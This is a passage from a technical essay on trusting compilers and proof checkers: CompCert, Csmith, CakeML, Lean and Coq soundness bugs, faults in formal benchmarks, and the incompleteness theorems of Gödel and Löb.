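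*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, applies the idea to programs from untrusted suppliers. The user publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may access only its own memory. The user's software reads the program and works out what must be true for it to comply. If the program reads item i of a list of n items, the condition is 0 ≤ i < n. The supplier sends a formal proof of all these conditions with the program, and the user verifies it with a small proof checker. If an attacker alters the program in transit, the checker rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program also complies with the policy. The proof covers only the policy, so a program that stays within its own memory can still compute the wrong answer.

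The certifying algorithms of McConnell and colleagues do the same for ordinary computations, outputting each answer with evidence that a checker can verify. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of 21 and 15 can output the answer 3 together with the numbers −2 and 3, since 21 × (−2) + 15 × 3 = 3. The checker confirms that 3 divides both 21 and 15 and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 21 and 15 also divides the left-hand side of the equation, so it divides 3 and cannot be larger than 3.

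In all three cases the producer can be arbitrarily complicated or unreliable, and can even be a language model. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code prove semantic preservation for one pass of CertiRocq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own language. She guided the work but wrote none of the proof code. Human experts had needed several months for a closely related pass, and the model used their proof as a template. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, since Rocq checks the proof, but someone still has to read the theorem to confirm that it states the intended property.

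### Where CompCert uses both methods

Most of CompCert relies on the proof about the compiler itself, but it checks individual outputs where that is easier. The main example is register allocation. A processor has a small number of registers, the storage slots that its instructions use directly, and two variables cannot share a register while the program still needs both values. Finding a good assignment is hard, similar to colouring a graph with few colours, but checking one is much easier. CompCert leaves the search to an unverified program written in OCaml and uses verified code to check the result.

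The connection between Coq and OCaml is a weak point in this arrangement. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain that Coq treats the OCaml program as a mathematical function, which always gives the same output for the same input, but an OCaml program may not behave this way. One of their examples is a function that returns the value of a counter and adds one to it at each call. Coq proves that two calls return equal values, but the values differ when the program runs. CompCert's register allocator has a few variables that persist between calls. Monniaux and Boulmé think this is unlikely to cause a wrong translation, but say this isn't obvious. A variant called CompCert-KVX treats some of its unverified helpers as functions that may give a different answer at each call, which removes the problem but makes the proofs more cumbersome.

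Specialists disagree about whether it is better to prove a compiler correct or to validate its output. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of seL4, a verified operating system kernel. He prefers to validate GCC's output because CompCert uses a different logic from the seL4 proofs and might interpret C differently. Regehr, who helped create the compiler tester Csmith, objects in a blog post, *Trust, But Verify*, that validation is quite difficult once the compiler optimises. Their concerns differ, and a better compiler proof would not settle Heiser's question of whether the two proofs are compatible.

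### Csmith

CompCert's theorem implies that the verified passes never mistranslate a program. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested this as part of a three-year search for compiler errors, reported in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number that summarises the values of its global variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong.

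This works only if the program has a single correct output, which an ordinary random program would not have. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases in which the compiler may choose the behaviour. Csmith analyses each program while generating it and discards any fragment that might lead to either. It also adds run-time checks, such as ones that prevent arithmetic overflow. About a tenth of the programs seem never to finish, so the testers stop them after a time limit.

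Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown errors to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the errors their highest priority. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. One version of GCC, which came with the Linux distribution Ubuntu, miscompiled a function that compares 1 with 255, and the function reported 1 as the larger.

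Comparing compilers' outputs cannot detect an error that all the compilers share. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest that most errors are in the passes that optimise a compiler's internal version of the program, and that these internal versions differ greatly between compilers. Their finding also supports double compilation, which depends on two compilers not making the same mistake.

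CompCert had errors too. Version 1.6 mistranslated a function that tests whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1, so the compiled code returned false instead of true. Yang and colleagues found six such errors, all in the unverified front end, which prepares the C text for the verified passes. Leroy later extended the proof to cover some of this code.

Two other errors came from the specification. CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit into the 16 bits available. The formal description of the processor didn't limit the size of this number, so the proof succeeded. The assembler, which turns assembly language into machine code, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

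After the corrections, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert without finding any wrong code. They had found errors in the optimising passes of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. Regehr later found no mistranslations when he ran a million random programs through version 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, which added an optimisation that copies short functions into the places that call them.

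Zero errors in a million trials puts the error rate below about three in a million, with 95 per cent confidence, but only for programs like those Csmith generates. In 2011 these programs contained no strings, recursion or decimal fractions. Regehr notes that with their optimisers off, GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, did almost as well in his tests. GCC made one error in the first million programs and none in the second. CompCert's advantage is that it optimises without making detectable errors. Its code runs about twice as fast as unoptimised GCC code and roughly ten per cent slower than GCC code with basic optimisation.

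In a reply to Regehr's post, Leroy wrote that Csmith had found "a bunch of nasty missing cases" in newer code for large integers. In these cases CompCert stopped with an internal error, which does not violate semantic preservation.

### What CompCert's proof leaves out

The CompCert manual estimates that the proof covers about 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms. Monniaux and Boulmé examined the unproved algorithms and everything else that must be right for the executable to be correct.

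| Part outside the proof | Faults they report |
|---|---|
| Interpretation of the C standard | An array of three bytes where the standard requires four, because CompCert confused two variables with the same name |
| Expansion of compound instructions | Wrong code for copying memory on four processor families |
| Printing of assembly text | The logical operation "nand" printed as "and" in CompCert-KVX |
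| Lists of the registers that each compound instruction overwrites | Incomplete lists for several processors, apparently without wrong code so far |
| Coq's extraction to OCaml | None that made CompCert mistranslate a program |

CompCert's proof treats a compound instruction as one instruction, but unverified code later expands it into several real ones. Some compound instructions used a register that the specification did not list. This was harmless because CompCert never kept lasting values in that register. But a developer could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct and released a compiler that generated wrong code.

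Most of the errors were in the last stage, which expands instructions and prints them as text. Monniaux and Boulmé consider these ordinary programming mistakes and recommend systematic testing. They add that researchers give much more attention to Coq's translation into OCaml, where nobody has found an error that affects CompCert. They also think a developer is very unlikely to prove something false by stumbling on a bug in Coq. That argument does not cover attackers, who would look for such bugs on purpose.

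Some of the remaining assumptions are rather arbitrary. For example, CompCert's proof assumes that 32-bit integer division is correct if the processor or a library performs it. The developers have to prove the division code correct only if CompCert generates it.

The proof also does not cover the assembler or the linker, which joins separately compiled files into one program. The company AbsInt sells a validator called Valex that checks these stages by translation validation, comparing the finished executable with CompCert's output.

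### A compiler compiled inside a prover

CompCert's proof covers functions written in Coq. Coq translates these functions into OCaml source code, which the OCaml compiler turns into an executable. CompCert's users must therefore trust the OCaml compiler. If it contained an attack like Thompson's, the executable could behave differently from the functions in Coq, even though the proof would still be valid.

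CakeML removes this dependence. It is a language based on Standard ML, with a verified compiler that researchers developed in the proof assistant HOL4. HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which people can define functions and prove theorems about them. The compiler is a function of this kind, here called comp. Kumar describes how three theorems about comp lead to a verified executable. Let s be the source code of the compiler, written in CakeML:

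1. For every program p, comp(p) behaves as p prescribes.
2. The program s computes the function comp.
3. comp(s) = e, where e is a particular list of low-level instructions.

The first theorem is semantic preservation, which people proved with a great deal of work, as in CompCert. The second comes from a tool that translates functions in the logic into CakeML code and produces a proof, for each translation, that the code computes the original function. The tool translated the compiler into 247 CakeML declarations.

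The third theorem comes from calculation inside the prover. If the logic contains the definition double(n) = n + n, HOL4 can replace double(3) with 3 + 3 and then with 6. Each replacement is a logical inference, so the result is a theorem, double(3) = 6. HOL4 works out comp(s) in the same way, but the calculation is much longer and the resulting theorem contains the whole of e.

By the first theorem, comp(s) behaves as s prescribes. By the second, s prescribes the function comp, and by the third, comp(s) is e. So e computes comp, and the instructions that the processor will execute are a correct compiler.

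In the version Kumar describes, e is bytecode (instructions for a simple imaginary machine), and further proofs connect it to real x86 machine code. He also placed the compiler in a larger verified program that reads source code, compiles it and runs the result. A theorem about the compiler alone applies only if the user starts the compiled program under the right conditions, which the larger program ensures. The CakeML website lists 8 intermediate languages and 6 processor architectures for the current compiler.

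Producing e involves no executable compiler, so no earlier compiler can insert hidden code into it. This removes the need to trust any compiler that would otherwise have translated s.

The user still trusts the definition of CakeML, the mathematical model of the processor, the real processor and the operating system. Kumar's version also needed a small unverified program to turn the machine code into a file that an operating system can load. Above all, the user trusts HOL4's logic and the program that implements it. An ordinary compiler produced that program, and an attacker could in principle corrupt the compiler so that HOL4 accepts a false theorem about e. People have since verified the kernels of proof assistants too.

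The evidence that CakeML's compiler is correct is the first theorem, which covers all programs. If comp turned a character into the wrong number, nobody could prove that theorem, provided the definition of the language gives the right one. The compiler gains no additional credibility from compiling itself, since even a compiler that consistently mistranslates \v can pass the bootstrap test. The calculation of comp(s) only transfers the guarantee from a function in the logic to instructions for a machine. It would do the same for a text editor written and verified as a function in HOL. The program is a compiler because people need the compiler as an executable.

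*A Minimalistic Verified Bootstrapped Compiler (Proof Pearl)* (Myreen, 2021) showed how to build a small verified compiler that compiles itself inside a prover. Korban's 2025 poster, *Bootstrapping a verified compiler for an imperative language in Rocq*, presents what he calls the first standalone bootstrapping of this kind in Rocq. He says it is also the first for an imperative language, in which programs consist of commands that change variables.

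The compiler is written as functions in Rocq, which lack the commands of the imperative language it accepts, so it cannot compile itself directly. Korban translates the compiler in two stages. An automatic proof search first turns it into a program in a small functional language and proves that the two agree. A verified translator then turns that program into the imperative language. Rocq runs the compiler on the result, producing assembly code to which the correctness theorem applies.

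Finally, Korban uses the assembly version to compile its own source again and checks that the output is identical. This is the old bootstrap test, but the theorem already implies that any output will match. On a real processor, a mismatch would point to something the theorem doesn't cover, such as the printing of the assembly text.

Korban's language is tiny, with whole numbers, arrays, loops and the ability to read and print single characters. The method avoids Coq's translation into OCaml, which CompCert still needs. Judging by Monniaux and Boulmé's findings, avoiding that step would have prevented none of CompCert's known errors. It is more useful against a deliberate attack on the OCaml compiler.

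### Two faults from 2026

Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so people can write a program in it and prove the program correct. In one recent project, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a library that compresses files. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. This is a weak specification on its own, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The project also proved facts about the compression format.

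*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how a blogger set a Claude agent to attack the library in April 2026. The agent used *fuzzing*, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. The blogger had removed the theorems and documentation in case the agent gave up on code it knew to be verified. After about 19 hours and more than 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, partly because Lean rules out many such errors even in unverified programs.

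The agent found two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads the structure of an archive, which had no proofs. It accepted any file size listed in the archive, so a 156-byte archive that listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, because it needs 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit processor, this sum wraps round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them, which overwrites other memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was awaiting approval. Proofs about Lean programs treat numbers and memory as mathematical objects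 and assume that the runtime implements them correctly.

In the lean-zip case, the theorems remained true even though the program could fail. But a fault that the security company Trail of Bits reported in September allowed people to derive a false theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how Lean accepted a short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem.

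The fault was in a function that extracts part of a text. In Lean's logic, requesting one byte at an extremely distant position gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original text. Normally this difference would affect only running programs. But Lean has a command, native_decide, that speeds up proofs by running compiled code and adding the result as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Trail of Bits used ordinary evaluation to prove that the extracted text was empty, and native_decide to prove that it was not. Any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved from that contradiction.

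Coq's fast evaluators carry a similar risk, and Monniaux and Boulmé mention a past error in one that let people prove a contradiction. HOL4's calculation of comp(s), as Kumar describes it, is slower but avoids this risk because every step is an inference in the logic.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch itself within five days. The kernel had worked properly, since it only drew valid conclusions from a false axiom. Users can protect themselves by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. For the proof of Fermat's theorem, the list included the axiom from native_decide, a sign that the proof relied on the compiler.

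## Proof checkers that check themselves

A verified compiler is only as reliable as the program that checked its proof. CompCert's users rely on Coq, and CakeML's on HOL4. If the checker accepts a false theorem, the compiler may translate programs wrongly despite its proof. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* mentions a case in which a theorem prover's announced solution to an open problem turned out to result from a bug in the prover.

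### Small kernels

Most of the code in a proof assistant helps people find proofs by searching, simplifying formulas and filling in routine steps. Developers can keep all this code out of the trusted base by letting only a small kernel create theorems.

HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines of OCaml and ten rules of inference. One rule is a function that takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns the theorem s = u. It takes two objects of type "theorem", checks that the right side of the first matches the left side of the second, and returns a new theorem object. OCaml allows only the kernel to create these objects. Suppose a faulty search program tries to get 2 = 1 + 2 by passing 2 = 1 + 1 and 3 = 1 + 2 to this rule. The terms 1 + 1 and 3 don't match, so the kernel reports an error. A bug in the search can waste time or miss a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem.

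This is the LCF design, named after an early prover from Edinburgh. Other provers meet the *de Bruijn criterion*, which requires them to output a complete proof that a much simpler program can check. In an LCF prover the proof exists only while the kernel performs its steps, but Harrison notes that developers can easily make the kernel record those steps.

Someone who trusts the OCaml compiler and the machine only has to check the kernel's 400 lines. People can read that much code, but they have missed errors in the kernels of HOL provers, so several groups have tried to prove kernels correct.

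### How F* certified its own typechecker

The name "self-certification" comes from the 2012 work of Pierre-Yves Strub, Nikhil Swamy, Cédric Fournet and Juan Chen on the language F*. Types in F* can state detailed specifications, so checking a program's types can amount to checking a proof about the program. *Self-Certification* describes these steps:

1. Strub and his colleagues wrote the core of a typechecker for F* in F* itself.
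2. They gave it a specification, also in F*, requiring it to compute only valid typing derivations.
3. They ran the typechecker on its own source code, which produced a derivation.
4. They exported this derivation to Coq, which checked it against a formal version of F*'s rules.
5. They applied theorems about those rules, also proved in Coq, and concluded that the typechecker meets its specification.

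After step 3 there is still no reason to trust the typechecker, because a faulty one could output a worthless derivation for its own source. Step 4 removes this circularity because Coq checks the derivation itself, regardless of which program produced it. In a comment under his post, ezyang remarks that valid certificates would be just as good if people got them by fortune telling.

The F* typechecker is itself an F* program, so the F* team could run it on itself and have Coq check the resulting derivation. That single check establishes that the typechecker's later derivations are valid too, so Coq doesn't have to check a derivation for every F* program. The method can therefore be used where Coq would be unsuitable, such as when checking code that arrives over a network just before it runs.

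The proof covers the typechecker's source code. ezyang points out that nobody had certified the compiler and runtime that F* used, so a compiler with an attack like Thompson's could still turn the correct source into a faulty executable.

If developers rewrite the F* typechecker but keep the rules of the language, the old typechecker can certify the new one. If they change the rules, the old typechecker can confirm that the new code follows the new rules, but it cannot check whether those rules are sound. The developers have to show that in Coq, by repairing the proofs they had for the old rules.

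### Harrison's two proofs

Harrison used HOL Light to verify HOL Light. He could have chosen Mizar, a prover with a stronger logic, but he knew HOL Light better. Because of Gödel's theorem, he could not expect to prove the consistency of HOL, the logic that HOL Light implements, in HOL itself. In 2006 he reported proofs of two closely related statements:

- HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent. The proof uses ordinary HOL.
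- HOL with its axiom of infinity is consistent. The proof uses HOL and one additional axiom, called I.

Both proofs construct a *model*, which assigns a set to every type in the logic so that all the axioms are true and the rules derive only true statements from true ones. A contradiction is false in the model, so the logic can't prove one.

HOL has two basic types, truth values and individuals, and builds further types from them by forming functions. Under the axiom of infinity, there are infinitely many individuals. Without the axiom, a model can have just one. In such a model, every type is finite. For example, there are two truth values and four functions from truth values to truth values. All of these finite sets fit inside one infinite set, which ordinary HOL provides.

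With the axiom of infinity, the model's individuals must form an infinite set, such as the natural numbers. The model must also contain the set of all sets of natural numbers, which is larger, the set of all sets of those, which is larger still, and so on. HOL cannot prove that a set large enough to hold all of these exists, so its existence is assumed as axiom I. Standard set theory proves that such a set exists, and Harrison sees nothing dubious in the axiom.

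A bug in HOL Light might have let it accept a false theorem about itself. Harrison gives two reasons not to worry much about this. First, it would be a strange coincidence if a bug that nobody had noticed elsewhere affected this particular proof. Second, HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different internal design.

The argument from coincidence is quite strong against accidental faults. Someone who honestly tries to prove a faulty function correct will get stuck where the function goes wrong, and could continue only by stumbling on a bug that lets the proof through. P(pass | faulty) is therefore low for accidental faults, whereas a compiler with a consistent error is certain to pass the bootstrap test. The argument doesn't cover someone who knows about the bug and exploits it.

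Harrison called his model of the kernel imperfect. It left out the rules that let users define new constants and types. The OCaml code also uses exceptions, which he had to imitate by hand, and it avoids rebuilding expressions by comparing memory addresses, which he could not represent.

### Correct code and consistent rules

Harrison introduced his proofs by writing that proving a proof checker consistent requires a logic that goes beyond the checker's own. Paulson (2021), in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, calls this potentially misleading because it has led people to believe that nobody can verify a proof checker in its own logic.

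Paulson separates the correctness of the code from the consistency of the rules. The code is correct if it performs each inference as the written rules prescribe. That is an ordinary claim about a program that manipulates formulas, and people can prove it in the same logic the program implements. Gödel's theorem restricts only proofs that the rules are consistent. Paulson would leave the question of consistency to logicians, and he finds most consistency proofs unsatisfactory because they more or less assume what they are supposed to prove.

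A variable-renaming bug shows the difference. HOL treats variables with the same name but different types as different variables. Let x:bool be a truth value and x:α a variable whose type α is still open. Consider the function that takes x:bool and returns x:α. It ignores its input, so for every truth value p,

(x:bool ↦ x:α)(p) = x:α

HOL Light lets users replace α with any type. If a faulty kernel replaces α with bool and does nothing else, the two variables become one:

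(x:bool ↦ x:bool)(p) = x:bool

The function now returns its input, so the left side is p. The theorem then becomes p = x for any two truth values, which includes true = false. A correct kernel first renames the input to x′, so the function's result still doesn't depend on it.

HOL's written rules require the renaming. Someone could prove those rules consistent and never notice the bug in the code. An attempt to prove that the code follows the rules would fail, because the code's result differs from the one the rules prescribe. Proving that code follows the rules requires no axiom about large sets.

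Harrison's method can also find such bugs, because his proofs cover a detailed model of the renaming code as well as the abstract rules. He reports that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers have involved renaming, and that they lead to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. The proof about the weaker logic is therefore useful, even though nobody uses HOL Light without that axiom. Paulson quotes the same observation and wants verification to focus on these bugs, so he and Harrison disagree more about how to describe the work than about what to verify.

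Another fault that Harrison mentions was in the rules themselves. Early versions of HOL let users define a constant by a formula containing a type variable that did not appear in the constant's own type. Suppose a user defines the constant c as "type α has exactly one member". Then c is true if α is a type with one member, and false if α is bool, which has two. But c is the same constant in both cases, so true = false. If a program implemented this rule correctly, a proof of the code's correctness would succeed. Only an attempt to prove the rules sound would reveal the fault.

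### From the rules to the machine code

Kumar proved in HOL4 that the entire inference system of HOL Light's kernel, including the rules for definitions that Harrison had left out, is sound with respect to a formal set theory. For full HOL, the consistency result assumes that a suitable set theory exists, and HOL4 cannot prove this without more axioms. He then wrote the kernel as functions in HOL4, proved that they follow the inference system, and showed how CakeML's verified compiler can turn them into x86-64 machine code.

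HOL4 checked these proofs, so the new prover had not yet verified itself. Kumar says it could in principle do so by checking the same proof, because HOL4 and HOL Light use essentially the same logic. Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Kumar and others presented in 2022, turns this work into a usable prover. It runs on CakeML and can process many of HOL Light's proof scripts. Its correctness theorem, also proved in HOL4, covers the machine code.

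Milawa comes closer to a literal self-proof. Davis extended his small basic checker in stages, each accepting larger proof steps than the last. Before using a new stage, he had the previous one check a proof that anything the new stage accepts is also provable in the basic system. This theorem is only about whether a proof exists, not whether the proved statement is true, so Milawa can prove it without proving its own consistency. Myreen and Davis later used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the machine code running Milawa follows that logic.

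Carneiro also avoids the problem by changing the theorem about his compiler-verifiers, which accept a program only with a proof that it meets its specification. To guarantee that every accepted program meets its specification, T, the theory in which those proofs are written, would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Carneiro settled for the weaker guarantee that T *proves* that each accepted program meets its specification. To certify the compiler-verifier itself, he uses T plus the axiom that T is consistent.

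Carneiro lists four assumptions behind the full guarantee: T is sound, the compilation method preserves what programs do, the code checks proofs correctly, and the code implements the compilation method correctly. Only the last two require inspecting the program, since the first two concern mathematical objects. Paulson makes a similar division.

### Coq and Lean

Provers for HOL, a fairly simple logic, had self-certified implementations years before Coq did. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) attributes this partly to the complexity of Coq's type theory and partly to the gap between type theory on paper and the efficient programs that implement it.

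Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020), in *Coq Coq Correct!*, describe one of the critical bugs that turn up in Coq about once a year. The code failed to make a substitution in a local definition, which could lead to a proof of False. Like Monniaux and Boulmé, they worry little about accidents but warn that a malicious developer could use such bugs to create fake proofs that are very hard to detect.

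Sozeau and his colleagues wrote a typechecker for Coq's core language in Coq and proved that it follows a formal statement of the rules. The rules for typing and calculation take up a few pages, far less than the code. The proof assumes *strong normalisation*, which means that every calculation in the language ends, whatever order its steps happen in. The typechecker depends on this because it often checks whether two expressions, such as 2 + 2 and 4, are equal by calculating both and comparing the results. If a calculation could go on forever, the comparison might never end, and Coq accepts only functions that end.

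Strong normalisation would imply that Coq is consistent, so Coq cannot prove it. Sozeau and his colleagues describe their result as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base. They add that if the assumption of strong normalisation turned out to be false, Coq would have a much more serious problem than a faulty typechecker.

The 2020 proof also assumed several other properties of the theory, and proofs of some of them were in progress. In 2024 Sozeau and colleagues published a proof that the typechecker is also complete, meaning that it accepts everything the rules allow. During this work they found that Coq's official typechecker was incomplete, and Coq 8.14 fixed the problem. A proof of soundness alone would not have revealed this fault, since a checker that rejects too much can still be sound. The verified typechecker leaves out some parts of Coq, including the module system,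 which developers use to organise large projects.

Lean's developers hoped that a simpler kernel would avoid Coq's problems. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. The developers extended the kernel for Lean 4 with faster arithmetic on large numbers and more flexible type definitions, and some soundness bugs got in. Carneiro takes this as a warning that good intentions are not enough, and recommends testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification.

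Lean4Lean is mainly a reimplementation, a complete typechecker for Lean 4 written in Lean, while the official kernel is in C++. Carneiro puts it at 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel, and it can check all of Mathlib, Lean's large mathematical library. People can also prove theorems about it in Lean, but this work is at an earlier stage. In January 2025, *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) listed a machine-readable version of the type theory, a soundness proof for the kernel and a machine-checked consistency proof as steps still to come.

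A soundness proof for Lean cannot simply copy the one for Coq, because the Coq proof assumes that calculations always end, and Broekhoff explains that in Lean's type theory they sometimes do not. No algorithm can decide in every case whether Lean's rules make two expressions equal. The typechecker therefore has to reject some proofs that the rules allow, so nobody can prove it complete the way Sozeau and colleagues did for Coq's.

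In 2019 Carneiro proved by hand that an earlier version of Lean's theory is consistent. He assumed the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) and the existence of *inaccessible cardinals*, sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Lean 4's new features change the theory, so the proof no longer applies directly.

| Project | What the proof establishes | Where the proof takes place | What it assumes |
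|---|---|---|---|
| F* | The core typechecker computes only valid derivations | F*, with one derivation checked in Coq | Coq is sound |
| HOL Light without infinity | The rules, and a model of the code, are consistent | HOL Light | Nothing beyond HOL |
| HOL Light with infinity | The same, for the full logic without definitions | HOL Light | A large enough set exists |
| Kumar's kernel and Candle | The rules are sound and the code follows them | HOL4 | A suitable set theory exists |
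| Milawa | Whatever the full prover accepts has a basic proof | Milawa | The basic checker is correct |
| Coq typechecker | The code accepts exactly what the rules allow | Coq | Calculations always end |
| Lean4Lean | Unfinished; the aim is that the code follows the rules | Lean | For consistency, inaccessible cardinals |
| Compiler-verifier | T proves that each accepted program meets its specification | T with an extra axiom | T is consistent |

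None of these logics proves its own consistency. A prover that verifies itself without a stronger axiom proves a theorem either about a weaker logic, as in Harrison's first proof, or about which proofs exist, as in Milawa.

### What a correct checker does not certify

In the slides for his 2006 talk, Harrison sets out a "robust view" that bugs in provers matter less than mistakes in specifications and models. A correct kernel doesn't settle whether the formal statement means what its author intended, which Pollack called the informal question.

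Benchmarks for AI provers show how often formal statements fail to match the intended mathematics. Each benchmark is a set of mathematical problems that people have translated into Lean, and a prover scores a point when Lean accepts its proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used benchmarks and later versions of them, about 10,000 problems in all. Programs written for the audit searched the Lean statements for common mistakes and produced 4,833 findings. In 398 cases a program also certified that something was wrong, for example by finding numbers that disprove the statement or by showing that its assumptions contradict each other.

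The other findings are warnings. A program might report a division because it could not prove that the divisor is never zero, even though the problem guarantees this elsewhere. The versions also share many problems, so the total can count the same mistake several times. The 4,833 findings in 10,000 problems therefore do not mean that half the problems are faulty.

Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. If a problem asks for a proof that a − b is never negative, and the translator makes a and b natural numbers, the problem becomes trivial.

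Other mistakes make a statement empty, because nothing can satisfy its assumptions. An early version of a problem in the benchmark CombiBench required N to be the smallest number of places after which a sequence repeats. The Lean version required that the sequence not repeat after any smaller number of places, including zero. But every sequence repeats after zero places, so no positive N could qualify. A prover could derive any conclusion from these assumptions, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

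Sometimes the original problem is wrong. One ProverBench problem concerns the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the statement to prove is that x + u√3 is always a power of 2 + √3, but x and u are swapped. For the solution x = 1 and y = 4, u is 2, so the correct expression, u + x√3, equals 2 + √3. The stated expression equals 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3, so no prover can prove the statement, however capable it is.

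Faulty problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues observed both effects when they tested provers on corrected problems. Scores can also be wrong because the kernel never checked a proof in the normal way. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let the command `apply?` report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

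Programs can find some of these mistakes, but people still have to judge whether a formal statement matches the original problem, and the auditors' judgement is open to question. The auditors criticise the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that a vector space V has finite dimension, which they say the theorem needs. The exercise asks for a subspace of V that shares only the zero vector with the null space of a linear map (the vectors that the map sends to zero) and that the map still sends onto its whole range. Given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, such a subspace exists in spaces of any dimension. The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise, and someone still has to decide whether that difference counts as a mistake.

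## What a formal system can prove about itself

None of the provers in the last section proves that its own logic is consistent, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931. The theorem concerns only the sentence that states a theory's own consistency, and only in theories that meet certain conditions. It doesn't show that no system can verify itself, though people often cite it as proof of that. Most attempts to get round the theorem change either the sentence or one of the conditions.

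### Gödel's theorem

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, an axiom system for the whole numbers. It has a few axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. It also has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula. Each induction axiom states that if the formula holds for 0, and holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x, then the formula holds for every number.

Kurt Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so statements about proofs become statements about numbers. A program can test whether a number x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic (PA), just as it can test whether x is prime. The consistency sentence, Con(PA), states that no x codes such a proof.

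Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, sets out what a theory T needs for the theorem to apply:

- A program can recognise T's axioms.
- T contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. A modest part of PA is enough.
- T is consistent.
- The formula for "T proves P", written □P, satisfies the three provability conditions below.

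A. If T proves P, then T proves □P.

B. T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).

C. T proves □P → □□P.

Condition A holds because T can check any finite proof by calculation. Condition B holds because a proof of P → Q and a proof of P combine into a proof of Q. Condition C is condition A proved inside T. Under these conditions, T does not prove Con(T).

Dropping a condition can change the result. Grobner gives the example of a rigged definition under which a sentence is "provable" if it has a proof and is not 0 = 1. Even a very weak theory can then prove that 0 = 1 is not "provable". But the rigged definition violates condition B, since the "provability" of P and of P → 0 = 1 no longer implies the "provability" of 0 = 1.

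From the 1990s on, Dan Willard built weak theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency, even though they use an ordinary definition of proof. These theories can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product, a fact Gödel's argument depends on. The proof of consistency is trivial, because Willard made the statement of each theory's consistency one of its axioms. The reason to believe that axiom is his separate proof, in a stronger theory, that it causes no contradiction.

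### Löb's theorem

The limits on what a theory T can prove about itself extend beyond consistency to its proofs of a particular statement P. The reflection principle for P, written □P → P, means that if T proves P, then P is true. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T proves this principle only if T also proves P. His theorem needs the same conditions as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, except that T need not be consistent.

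The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel's numbering makes it possible to construct L so that T proves it equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 1 by condition A.
3. □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by condition B.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3 by condition B.
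5. □L → □□L, by condition C.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □P → P, by assumption.
8. □L → P, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, from lines 1 and 8.
10. □L, from line 9 by condition A.
11. P, from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines, which don't use the assumption, show only that a proof of L would lead to a proof of P. The assumption lets us infer P from "T proves P", which gives line 8. Line 8 is what L states, so L is provable, and P follows.

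Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians believe the statement "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true." But if PA proved that statement, it would also prove the conjecture itself, which is still unproved.

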